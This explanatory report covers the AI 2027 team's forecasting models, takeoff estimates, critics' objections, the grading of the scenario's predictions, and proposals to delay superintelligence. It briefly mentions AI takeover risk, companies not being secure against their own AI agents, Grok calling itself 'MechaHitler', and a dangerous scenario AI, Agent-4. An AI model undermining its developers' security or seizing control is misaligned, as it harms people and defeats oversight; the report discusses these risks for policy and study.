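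The scale is even more speculative above the human range. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is about nine standard deviations above the median, which would make its experiments roughly 50 times as valuable. A survey of 12 people gave some support for the scale among human researchers, but it couldn't show whether any person or AI could choose experiments that well.

### Why automation came three to five years later

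To compare the old and new models, the team set every parameter to its median. The April time-horizon model then predicted a superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the last, and in September 2028 if not. The new model predicted December 2031. Doublings also get shorter in the new model's median case, so the team explained the five-year difference from the January 2027 date.

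| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before an SC arrives | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth of the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Including the compute needed for experiments | 1 year |

The later forecast comes mostly from a change in how the model treats AI's help with research. The April model ignored diminishing returns to software research, which the team had begun to correct in May 2025. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up research in the years before a superhuman coder (SC). About half of that overestimate came from the bug in the progress multiplier, and the rest came from assuming that AI's help would build up faster than it does in the new model.

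The experiment-compute entry is a separate correction. The April model counted only labour as an input to software progress, so in that model a company could speed up research by adding AI coders, whether or not it had enough chips for experiments.

Little of the shift came from AI progressing more slowly than expected. The team attributed only 0.6 years to 80% time horizons growing more slowly than its old median parameters had predicted, and this didn't account for Claude Opus 4.5's strong result on the 50% measure, which was some evidence in the other direction. Corrections to the old time-horizon model had also made its median more than two years later before the new model came out, so the later dates are better evidence of mistakes in the April forecast than of a slowdown in AI.

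The December 2025 model still gave a 9% chance that a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive before the original time-horizon model's median date.

### The chance of a fast takeoff

With Lifland's parameters, the new model gives a 26% chance that ASI follows an AC within a year and a 43% chance that it follows within three years. The median gap is about five years. In the fastest simulations, AI goes from SAR to ASI in months. In others, the acceleration fades, and AI companies need much more compute to reach ASI.

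The new model gives a 38% chance that takeoff from a superhuman coder (SC) lasts no longer than about a year, the median in the April forecast. A taste-only singularity also occurs in 38% of simulations, but the match is a coincidence. In 17% of simulations, b is 0.7 or lower, so AI's taste compounds at least as strongly as in the April forecast.

Very slow takeoffs are also less likely than in the April forecast. The December model assumes that companies keep adding chips, which the April forecast did not, so AI can reach superintelligence even if each doubling of research taste takes longer than the last.

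Takeoff also tends to last longer in the model when it starts later. In one test, the model's developers delayed an AC until about 2040 by changing either the current doubling time or the rate at which doublings shorten. Takeoff lasted a little over four years in both cases, compared with 2.7 years under the original settings. They thought this was mainly because compute grows more slowly in the model by 2040.

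Another reason early automation tends to bring a faster takeoff is that, under the model's assumptions, AI that improves quickly at coding will probably also improve quickly at research taste. Among simulations with an SC in 2027, 35% have a b below the April value, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that later takeoffs would be slower, because by then companies might have enormous amounts of compute ready for the first AI able to automate research.

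A revision in mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), included a change that reduced the chance of very fast takeoffs.

### Lifland's and Kokotajlo's own forecasts

Lifland's all-things-considered forecast puts AC later than the model does and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) earlier. The table combines his December figures with the TED-AI dates that the AI Futures Project explained in January 2026.

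| Forecast | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for AC | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| 90% chance of AC by | 2062 | 2085 |
| Median date for TED-AI | About mid-2036 | January 2035 |
| ASI within one year of AC | 26% | 30% |
| ASI within three years of AC | 43% | 60% |

He moved his forecast for the AC about a year and a half later, mostly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes. He was glad he had made the same kind of adjustment in April, but this one was smaller because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly.

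Lifland was also concerned that the model assumes companies' training data improves in proportion to their algorithms. If AI-generated data turns out to be a poor substitute for data from people, progress could be slower. He thought that modelling data explicitly would probably lengthen the forecast a little.

Lifland moved TED-AI earlier because he thought progress after an AC could be faster than the model predicts. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and AI's effects on the wider economy. Factories take longer to build than software, but he thought even a year might be enough for these effects to matter. Companies with abundant AI labour could also choose research that needs fewer experiments. The two adjustments shorten the time between his medians for AC and TED-AI from about five and a half years to two and a half.

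These changes are reasonable, but they rely on judgement as much as the model does. The chip and economic effects matter especially for slow takeoffs, since a software explosion lasting months leaves little time to build factories. That fits Lifland's figures, which raise the chance of a takeoff under three years much more than the chance of one under a year.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median dates and widened the range around them. He felt intuitively that an AC was no more than five years away, but he suspected this was wrong and mostly followed the model. He gave a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. His median for TED-AI was December 2030, four years before Lifland's. He too expected a faster takeoff than the model's, with a median of 1.5 years from AC to ASI.

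He worried in particular that current AI might be weak at learning continuously from experience and at learning from as little data as people do. He thought AI companies might solve both problems within a few years, or automate most AI research without solving them. For example, many copies of an AI could pool what they learned, and companies could keep updating the AI's weights.

He trusted the takeoff results less than the coding dates. The model treats experiment compute as the bottleneck, and he wanted to examine delays from steps that must happen in sequence more closely. The team also warned that its conversion of AI research skill into general ability was very rough, so the dates for TED-AI and ASI are less well supported than those for AC.

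### Objections to the model

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published the most detailed criticism in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa found that changing one of them, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast for the AC from 2028 to 2049. He doubted that time horizons were defined well enough to settle that parameter's value.

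The size of this effect depends on the other settings. With Kokotajlo's parameters, switching to constant doublings delays the AC by five years, to 2034. If horizons also keep doubling every four months, the date is 2030. The shape of the curve matters more with Lifland's 125-year requirement, because reaching it takes more doublings.

Kwa's own model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It estimates the share of AI research tasks that AI can do (f) and assumes that human labour on the remaining tasks sets the pace:

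increase in effective human labour = 1 / (1 − f)

If AI does half the work, people can put twice as much labour into the rest, and if it does 99%, they can put in 100 times as much. Kwa assumed that AI was already doing 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026 and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. His median date for 99% automation was 2032, even though he left out doublings that get shorter over time, full automation and separate improvements in research taste, all of which drive the fastest runs of the AI Futures Model.

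This result shows that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on horizons becoming infinite. But it isn't fully independent evidence, because Kwa based his model's structure on the AI Futures Model and took his inputs from other models and from asking people. He spent about 15 hours on the work. The AI Futures team thought his model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and he agreed that his overall view was more uncertain.

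They also disagreed about whether coding uplift, the speedup engineers get from AI, would give more precise forecasts. Kwa argued that if AI helped little before 2025 and substantially by 2026, the share of automated work must be rising quickly, which would make the model's latest dates unlikely. The team replied that there was too little good evidence to know what trend uplift followed. Both sides expected better data to help. Kokotajlo would have preferred to extrapolate uplift from the start, partly because he feared that by 2027 METR would no longer be able to measure horizons.

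Another objection is that the argument that horizons must eventually become infinite describes how METR's measure relates to AI's abilities, and gives no reason to expect those abilities sooner. An AI's horizon could rise sharply while its usefulness to researchers grew steadily. The team answered that a very long horizon would itself be strong evidence that AI could automate coding. That is true if the tests resemble real work closely enough, but the 125-year requirement exists because the tests don't match real work that closely.

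The recent pace of growth in time horizons may not last either. AI companies greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning from 2024, starting from a low base, and can't keep multiplying it at the same rate once it takes up most of their training compute. Kokotajlo thought this explained the faster trend better than the start of growth towards infinite horizons did, and he expected growth to slow. Lifland's doubling time of 5.5 months partly allows for this, since it is longer than the recent trend's.

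Researchers disagree even more about takeoff. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a similar equation for software progress, but makes research effort depend only on experiment compute. AI labour then has no effect, however good the AIs' research taste, and software can't improve explosively without more chips. The paper makes this assumption because it is plausible and simplifies the calculation, but measurements haven't established it.

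Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a chance of about 60% that progress would accelerate after AI automated AI research, compared with 38% for a taste-only singularity in the AI Futures Model. The percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because Davidson and Houlden mainly use past improvements in software efficiency, while Lifland and Kokotajlo focus on research taste.

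The AI Futures Model assumes that research taste improves automatically as effective compute grows, which is open to question. Human researchers acquire much of their taste by seeing which experiments work, and what they learn can become outdated as AI changes. If AI systems also have to keep learning taste from experiments, a shortage of chips would limit both how many experiments they could run and how quickly they learned to choose better ones.

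## The 2026 updates and the scenario's record so far

With the December 2025 model, the AI 2027 team's forecast dates were the latest they had been since publication. They began to move earlier again in April 2026. By November, all the team's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, as in the scenario.

### AGI medians since 2018

The AI Futures Project reconstructed Kokotajlo's and Lifland's earlier AGI medians from old posts and surveys. AGI here means top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), though some early statements were about slightly different milestones. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that both forecasters announced in April 2026.

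| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
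| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland's first forecast was late because he suspected that people who go into AI safety are unusually inclined to expect AGI soon. He moved his forecast to 2050 in 2022, after AI did much better on math and general knowledge tests than he and other forecasters had predicted. In December 2024 he moved it to 2032, because early versions of the coder forecast gave earlier dates than he expected and AI's scores on RE-Bench were higher than he would have guessed.

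The same research led Kokotajlo to move his forecast the other way, from 2027 to 2028, in February 2025. He changed it mainly because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument had convinced him, though he suspected it did so only because other events, such as slower gains from pretraining, had already shaped his intuitions.

After publication, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later. Kokotajlo moved his to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and by November 2025 he thought events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. Lifland moved his to 2033 because of the corrections to the timelines model and a METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. He then moved it to 2035 because of early results from the AI Futures Model.

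### April 2026: faster progress in coding

On 2 April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, having already moved it slightly earlier since December. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the changes mostly to faster coding progress than the team had expected.

METR's revised set of tasks showed a steeper trend in time horizons than the old set, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on that trend. Lifland shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Kokotajlo shortened his to 4. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an AC from three work-years to one. With a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone would move his forecast for an AC about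 six months earlier.

The team saw supporting evidence outside METR's tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also kept predicting that AI would automate their work sooner than the team expected, but the team gave this little weight because many other researchers disagreed.

Most of these reasons are new measurements, whereas the team's shift to later dates in 2025 came largely from corrections to its forecasting models. Kokotajlo's lower requirement is harder to assess. A strong new AI model is evidence of progress, but it supports a lower requirement only if it does more real work than its time horizon would suggest.

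Lifland answered a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog who asked why he and Kokotajlo still differed. He changed Kokotajlo's settings to his own one at a time:

| Settings | Date of an AC |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median values | June 2028 |
| With Lifland's doubling time of 4.5 months | October 2028 |
| With Lifland's required horizon of 125 years as well | December 2029 |
| All of Lifland's median values | November 2029 |

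Fourteen of the 18 months come from the required horizon, which nobody can measure. Lifland thought an AC would need to be more reliable than Kokotajlo thought, and that it would have to automate longer tasks. They also disagreed about how to count the time for work that many people do in parallel. Lifland described a further "pure vibes-level difference" apart from the settings. Kokotajlo thought extrapolating from coding agents pointed to 2027 or 2028, while Lifland thought it pointed to a later date.

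On takeoff, Lifland and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about how quickly AI's research taste improves. When Lifland put his estimate into Kokotajlo's version of the model, the time from an AC to superintelligence (ASI) rose from 1 year to 1.75 years.

### August 2026: coding uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project considered its reliance on time horizons a serious weakness, because nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an automated coder (AC), or whether any finite horizon does. In August 2026 it added two other ways to estimate when AI would automate coding. One extrapolates coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up engineers, and the other extrapolates AI companies' revenue. Each forecaster then combined the results from all three methods, and the team gave uplift the most weight.

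In its simple form, the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only AI's contribution, since an uplift of 1 means no speedup at all. The wait for an AC is then:

months = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers work twice as fast, that an AC would correspond to a 20-fold speedup, and that the speedup minus 1 was doubling every 5 months. Rising from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, an AC would arrive in May 2028.

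The next table changes one value at a time. The alternative values come from evidence the team discussed, and the dates are calculated from the formula.

| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Months | Date of an AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
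| An AC corresponds to an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold uplift in an internal survey in April 2026. The two lowest values are the ends of the range METR found in a study of developers. METR thought its results were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 lies between the survey and the study, and he also drew on a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI made research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive.

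There is even less evidence for the doubling time. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 1.25 with a model from September 2025 and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later, so uplift minus 1 had risen twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. The team lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

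The team argued that exaggeration by employees would not distort the trend much unless it had been getting worse. But when uplift is close to 1, a small error can change the trend a lot. If the true figure in September had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, uplift minus 1 would have risen only sixfold. The two surveys also weren't alike, since the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the later one was a geometric mean.

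In the full AI Futures Model, the doubling time shortens as AI approaches full automation, and AI speeds up its own development. According to a reader's comment to the AI Futures Project that quoted its forecast pages, the median with Kokotajlo's uplift settings was October 2027, seven months earlier than in the simple calculation. The 80% interval ran from November 2026 to May 2031.

Another reader objected that speeding up human programmers, by any amount, doesn't show that a company could do without them. One of the forecasters replied that AI was gradually taking over more of the work, so uplift was a reasonable guide to how much remained. That holds for most of the transition, but less so near the end. If the time people spend on the remaining tasks limits the overall speed, an uplift of 20 means that AI does 95% of the work, and a company might still need its engineers for the other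 5%.

The revenue method relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points, and the index rises about 15 points a year. The team expected revenue growth to slow soon and used a median rate of five- to sevenfold a year. Each forecaster then guessed the leading company's revenue when it first had an AC. At the team's growth rates, a guess ten times too low would make the forecast 14 to 17 months too early.

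Readers trusted this method least. Revenue can rise because companies are trying AI out or because chip suppliers are financing their own customers, and it can stay low if competing labs force prices down. The team acknowledged that the method leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as the share of its chips a company uses for serving customers rather than for research.

### Slightly earlier dates, slightly slower takeoff

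Together the changes made the team's August dates slightly earlier. According to the reader's figures, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was now November 2028, but his most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028, and his chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. The reader also noticed that his median for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) was December 2028, a month after his median for TED-AI, which is supposed to match top experts at nearly everything, including AI research. The discrepancy is small, but it shows that these dates are not precise to the month.

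The forecast takeoff became somewhat slower because the model now simulates the training of the leading AI. Previously, a better algorithm immediately made the company's AI more capable. Now the company first has to train a new AI with the algorithm, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

Lifland partly offset this by assuming that AI's research taste improves faster. He based the change on unpublished work by P-Zero Research, in whose preliminary results Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Brendan Halstead, who helped build the December model and gave his own forecasts for the first time in August, took the same results as a reason to expect automated coding sooner.

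Halstead still lowered the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%. This was partly because AI might become able to do engineers' work before it could be trusted to, and companies would then have to keep engineers to check it. He also gave a 25% chance that delays would keep the time from an AC to TED-AI above six months, however fast the rest of the research went.

The team also decided that, from August, every forecast would assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdowns such as government intervention. Its documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none.

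Like the April 2025 coder forecast, the new dates leave out any effect of treaties, laws or company pauses. This makes them clearer but harder to refute. If 2028 ended without an automated coder after several long pauses in training, Kokotajlo's estimate could still have been correct for a world without those pauses.

### How independent the three methods are

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date for an AC. He had chosen the inputs without working out the results, so the agreement made him slightly more confident. Also in the team's favour, one member had named uplift and revenue as promising indicators in April, in the LessWrong discussion of the *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), before the team had built either into its model.

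However, all three methods use the same simulation. Each one determines how much effective compute an AC requires, and the simulation then calculates when a company will have that much. A mistake in the forecast of chip supply or software progress would therefore affect all three dates. The methods' evidence also overlaps, since Anthropic's staff answered the uplift surveys, its sales shaped the revenue trend, and its models account for many of the recent records in METR's tests.

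The same person chose the least certain number in each method: the required horizon, the present uplift and the revenue that goes with an AC. Reasonable changes to any of these can move the date by six months or more. The AI Futures Project conceded that its forecasters might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing beliefs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift values.

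The agreement rules out a conflict, such as horizons pointing to 2028 and revenue to 2040, that the team would have had to explain. But three similar dates from one forecaster and one simulation are much weaker evidence than three from separate research groups would be.

### Grading the scenario

The team's fourth forecasting method is to compare events with AI 2027 and lengthen or shorten the rest of its timeline to match. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

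| Prediction in AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon follows a typical run of the April 2025 model with an early SC | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| 80% time horizon follows the graph first shown with the scenario | 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| OpenAI earns revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
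| An AI company reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading lab is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals | 0 to 2 months |

The biggest shortfall was in how much AI sped up software research. The team estimated that the speedup at the end of 2025 was about as large as they had originally thought it was at the start of the year. One of the forecasters told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that the grade was arguably too harsh, because AI's help had grown a good deal during the year, but from a lower starting point than the team had assumed before METR's trial.

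The overall figure depends on how the team averages the results. The 15 predictions average 75%, with a median of 84%. But seven of them concern computing power, so the team averaged by category instead, which gave 58% to 66%. It judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace, though it admitted that one passage described what was already true in April 2025. It also noted a possible miss in the prediction that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, because xAI's chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler".

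The team converts a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's timeline, counted from April 2025, by that pace. In the scenario, an AC arrives around the start of 2027, after 21 months. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027. At 65%, it would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from a change in the grading, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. The team dropped its older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. This removed SWE-bench, where the actual gain had been only a fifth of the predicted one. The team also began grading the speedups from public and internal AIs separately.

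The team thought its early 2026 chapter, on coding automation, had been very accurate, but it considered the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. China did not appear to have merged its AI projects or made acquiring computing power an overriding priority. The chapter was more accurate on details. China's models were about seven months behind the best American ones, compared with six in the scenario, and 12% still seemed a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's computing power.

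AI 2027's other wrong prediction was about security. In the scenario, OpenBrain can by this point protect itself against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The team didn't think Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level, because neither was yet secure against its own AI agents, though their protection of model weights might be better.

These misses have little effect on the dates, but they do affect the rest of the scenario, in which the Oversight Committee makes its choice while a determined and centralised Chinese project is two months behind. Even if AI reaches the scenario's capabilities on time, governments could face a different decision.

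The team's largest error was its forecast of public concern about AI. The survey it had chosen to measure this showed no increase, and the team later wondered whether it had picked the wrong one. It may have, but forecasters who look for a better measure only after a miss will tend to raise their own scores.

Epoch AI's analysis of a survey of more than 400 people offers a partial check, although the AI Futures Project helped to write it. Respondents tried to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025:

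| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

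The survey and AI 2027 both overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern. Survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so grading near-term predictions gives limited evidence about whose timeline is right. Epoch AI pointed out that people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

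AI 2027's grades have the same limitation. They cover only the part of the scenario that extends existing trends, so a pace of 65% or 90% doesn't show whether progress will speed up enormously afterwards.

For the end of 2026, the scenario has the leading company earning at a rate of $55 billion a year and AI making software research 1.9 times as fast. In a typical run of the April 2025 model with the scenario's timing, the 80% time horizon is about three work-weeks by then. The horizon would have to double about every six weeks to reach that from the 3 hours METR measured in May.

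### November 2026: back to 2027

*Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), a statement to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, gave about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's forecast was much earlier by 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that he and all his co-authors thought a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down substantially.

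The team changed its mind because a new METR estimate suggested that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. The team calculated that AI alone was speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario.

The estimate is very uncertain, however, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The next table converts each overall speedup into AI 2027's progress multiplier, which covers only algorithmic progress, and matches it with a date in the scenario. The conversion assumes AI accounts for the same share of the acceleration throughout METR's range.

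| Anthropic's pace compared with its past | Speedup due to AI | Equivalent progress multiplier | When the scenario reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 2.5 | Around the start of 2027 |
| 3 times | 2.4 | 3.8 | About March 2027 |

If the low end of METR's range is right, reality is still well behind the scenario. But the central estimate is a more relevant test of AI 2027 than benchmark scores or revenue, because it concerns AI's effect on AI research, the feedback that drives the scenario.

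Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that their calculations might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any error would change the main conclusion. Readers found bugs in the team's 2025 models, so the exact five-month lead deserves less confidence than the general finding that AI is now noticeably speeding up research. METR's estimate also covers only one company.

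Others also revised their forecasts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, is among those who still expect a longer wait. In a conversation published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. For 2027, he predicted AIs that could beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly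 human speed.

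## What the authors now recommend: AI 2040 and domestic pacing rules

The AI 2027 team made its main policy recommendations in July and August 2026, a few months before it moved its forecasts back to 2027. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, known as Plan A, is a second scenario, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Dean, Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt wrote it as a recommendation, not a prediction, though they think it is plausible enough to aim for.

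In August, some of the same people proposed rules that the US government could impose on American AI companies without waiting for China.

### The deal in AI 2040

In AI 2040, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the two governments did nothing. Pressure to act builds during the presidential campaign, as people keep asking both candidates what they will do about AI and the candidates propose increasingly drastic measures. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that this requires political leaders to accept by 2028 that a race to superintelligence is under way and that any response has to involve China.

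The governments then negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production. Frontier development stops for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *View*. AI still improves over the decade, mostly because countries keep adding computing power. The deal deliberately holds back improvements in algorithms.

The plan includes three main safeguards against cheating:

- Inference-only retrofitting changes data centres so that they can run existing AIs but can't train new ones. Engineers would have to develop this in advance. Otherwise, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while.
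- Total research transparency means that everyone has to publish their AI research. This makes cheating easier to detect and lets more people work on safety. It also discourages companies from making their AIs more capable, since competitors would get the results for free.
- Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to stop either country from profiting if the deal collapses. By then, both would have huge numbers of chips that they weren't using to develop AI. If they could suddenly use them all for research, a very fast takeoff might follow.

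The extra decade gives researchers time to solve alignment and governments time to test and correct their rules. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers", and in their economic model the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. A "Citizen's Dividend" shares the gains with everyone.

The delay ends with the creation of superintelligence in 2040. The scenario also sketches alternatives, including Plan S, a much longer halt that supporters hope would last more than 25 years. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author said Plan S might be better than Plan A.

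How long a delay people want depends largely on how hard they think alignment is. A commenter who thought it was extremely hard wanted to use the delay to make people intelligent enough to solve it. The author thought that raising intelligence across the whole population would almost certainly take more than 30 years.

### Plan A and the slowdown ending

| | Slowdown ending | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
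| When action begins | October 2027, six months before superintelligence | Before superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, after pressure during the 2028 campaign |
| Time gained | Four months, compared with the race ending | Ten years |
| Who decides | A committee of company leaders and officials, and the President | The US and Chinese governments |
| What must already be in place | A lead over China, an older AI to go back to, and legal authority to pool compute | Ways to check data centres, auditors whom both countries accept, and leaders willing to make a deal |

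Ten years is 30 times as long as the delay in AI 2027's slowdown ending. In that time, governments could replace a rule that didn't work, and researchers could test an alignment method for years before relying on it. Outsiders could also examine the research, whereas OpenBrain keeps its work secret.

However, Plan A requires governments to act on weaker evidence than the leaked memo in the slowdown ending. They would have to accept enormous restrictions before anyone had caught an AI as dangerous as Agent-4.

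### What depends on the 2030 date

The following table applies Plan A to an earlier and a later date. It is an illustration, not part of the authors' scenario.

| Part of Plan A | Superintelligence due in early 2028 | Superintelligence due in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from the 2028 campaign | Too late | Leaders would need to stay interested for years, or act after a later election |
| Retrofitted data centres | Probably not ready, so countries would have to switch chips off | More time to develop the technology, but more chips to change |
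| A ten-year delay | Until 2038 | Until 2045, though alignment research might need less extra time |
| Public research and outside auditors | Could start before a deal | Still useful |

The political schedule is most closely tied to 2030. Technology for checking data centres would be useful whenever superintelligence arrived, and a later date would make it easier to finish. The case for a full ten-year delay would be weaker if researchers had already used the extra years to make AI safer.

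An earlier date is a bigger problem for the plan. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) that Lifland and colleagues now forecast for 2027 would arrive before the 2028 election. Mowshowitz argued that a good plan has to work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. Plan A as written does not work if they come in 2027. Governments could start its measures sooner, but with less preparation.

### Rules for American companies

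In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. Pacing means controlling when companies develop AIs above a given level of capability. The following week, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which contains four tentative proposals for pacing AI development within the United States.

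All four rules would apply to companies developing frontier AI in the United States and would cover even the models they use only internally. Lifland and his co-authors assumed that the federal government would enforce them, but thought state laws or agreements between companies might be enough for some of the rules.

| Rule | What a company would have to do | How this slows development |
|---|---|---|
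| Temporary pause | Stop improving its frontier models, for example by using all its compute to serve outside customers | It leaves no compute for frontier training |
| Compute minimums | Use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, for example | It leaves 5% for making AI more capable |
| Age limit for research AIs | Use an AI in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months ago, for example | Each new AI starts speeding up research later |
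| Risk cap | Keep its estimated existential risk below a limit, such as 1% a month | The company has to slow down or take more precautions when the risk gets too high |

The authors would use the pause as a stopgap, then introduce either the compute minimums or the age limit. They consider a well-run risk cap the best system, but it would take longer to prepare.

#### Limiting compute

Kokotajlo later told the Senate that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half their compute on AI research and development. The compute minimums would leave 5%, and the AI Futures Project assumed that published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. The effective share would therefore fall from about 50% to 10%.

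Research would slow by less than a factor of five, because experiment compute has diminishing returns. With the exponent of 0.65 used in the December 2025 model, a company with a fifth of the compute could still do about 35% as much experimental work, even if compute were its only bottleneck. It would also have less compute for training.

The authors want companies to publish their safety research because they doubt that regulators can reliably distinguish it from work on capabilities. If a company secretly used its safety allocation to improve its AIs, it would use up its own resources and have to share the results with its competitors. But too much openness could make the safety research less useful, since companies might keep their best algorithms out of it to protect them. The authors would therefore start with a minimum safety allocation of about 5%, adjust the rules on secrecy, and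 then raise the minimum to perhaps 25%.

Frontier companies could also try to get around the minimum for outside customers. For example, another company could use their AIs to produce training data and sell it back to them. The authors would ban frontier companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and would give auditors extensive access to check compliance.

#### Limiting the AIs that do research

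The age limit has the greatest effect when AI is improving quickly. Under a nine-month limit, OpenBrain could use Agent-2 for research in October 2027, but not Agent-3 or Agent-4. Its research speedup would be threefold instead of at least 50-fold. Without Agent-3's help, the company probably wouldn't have built Agent-4 by then.

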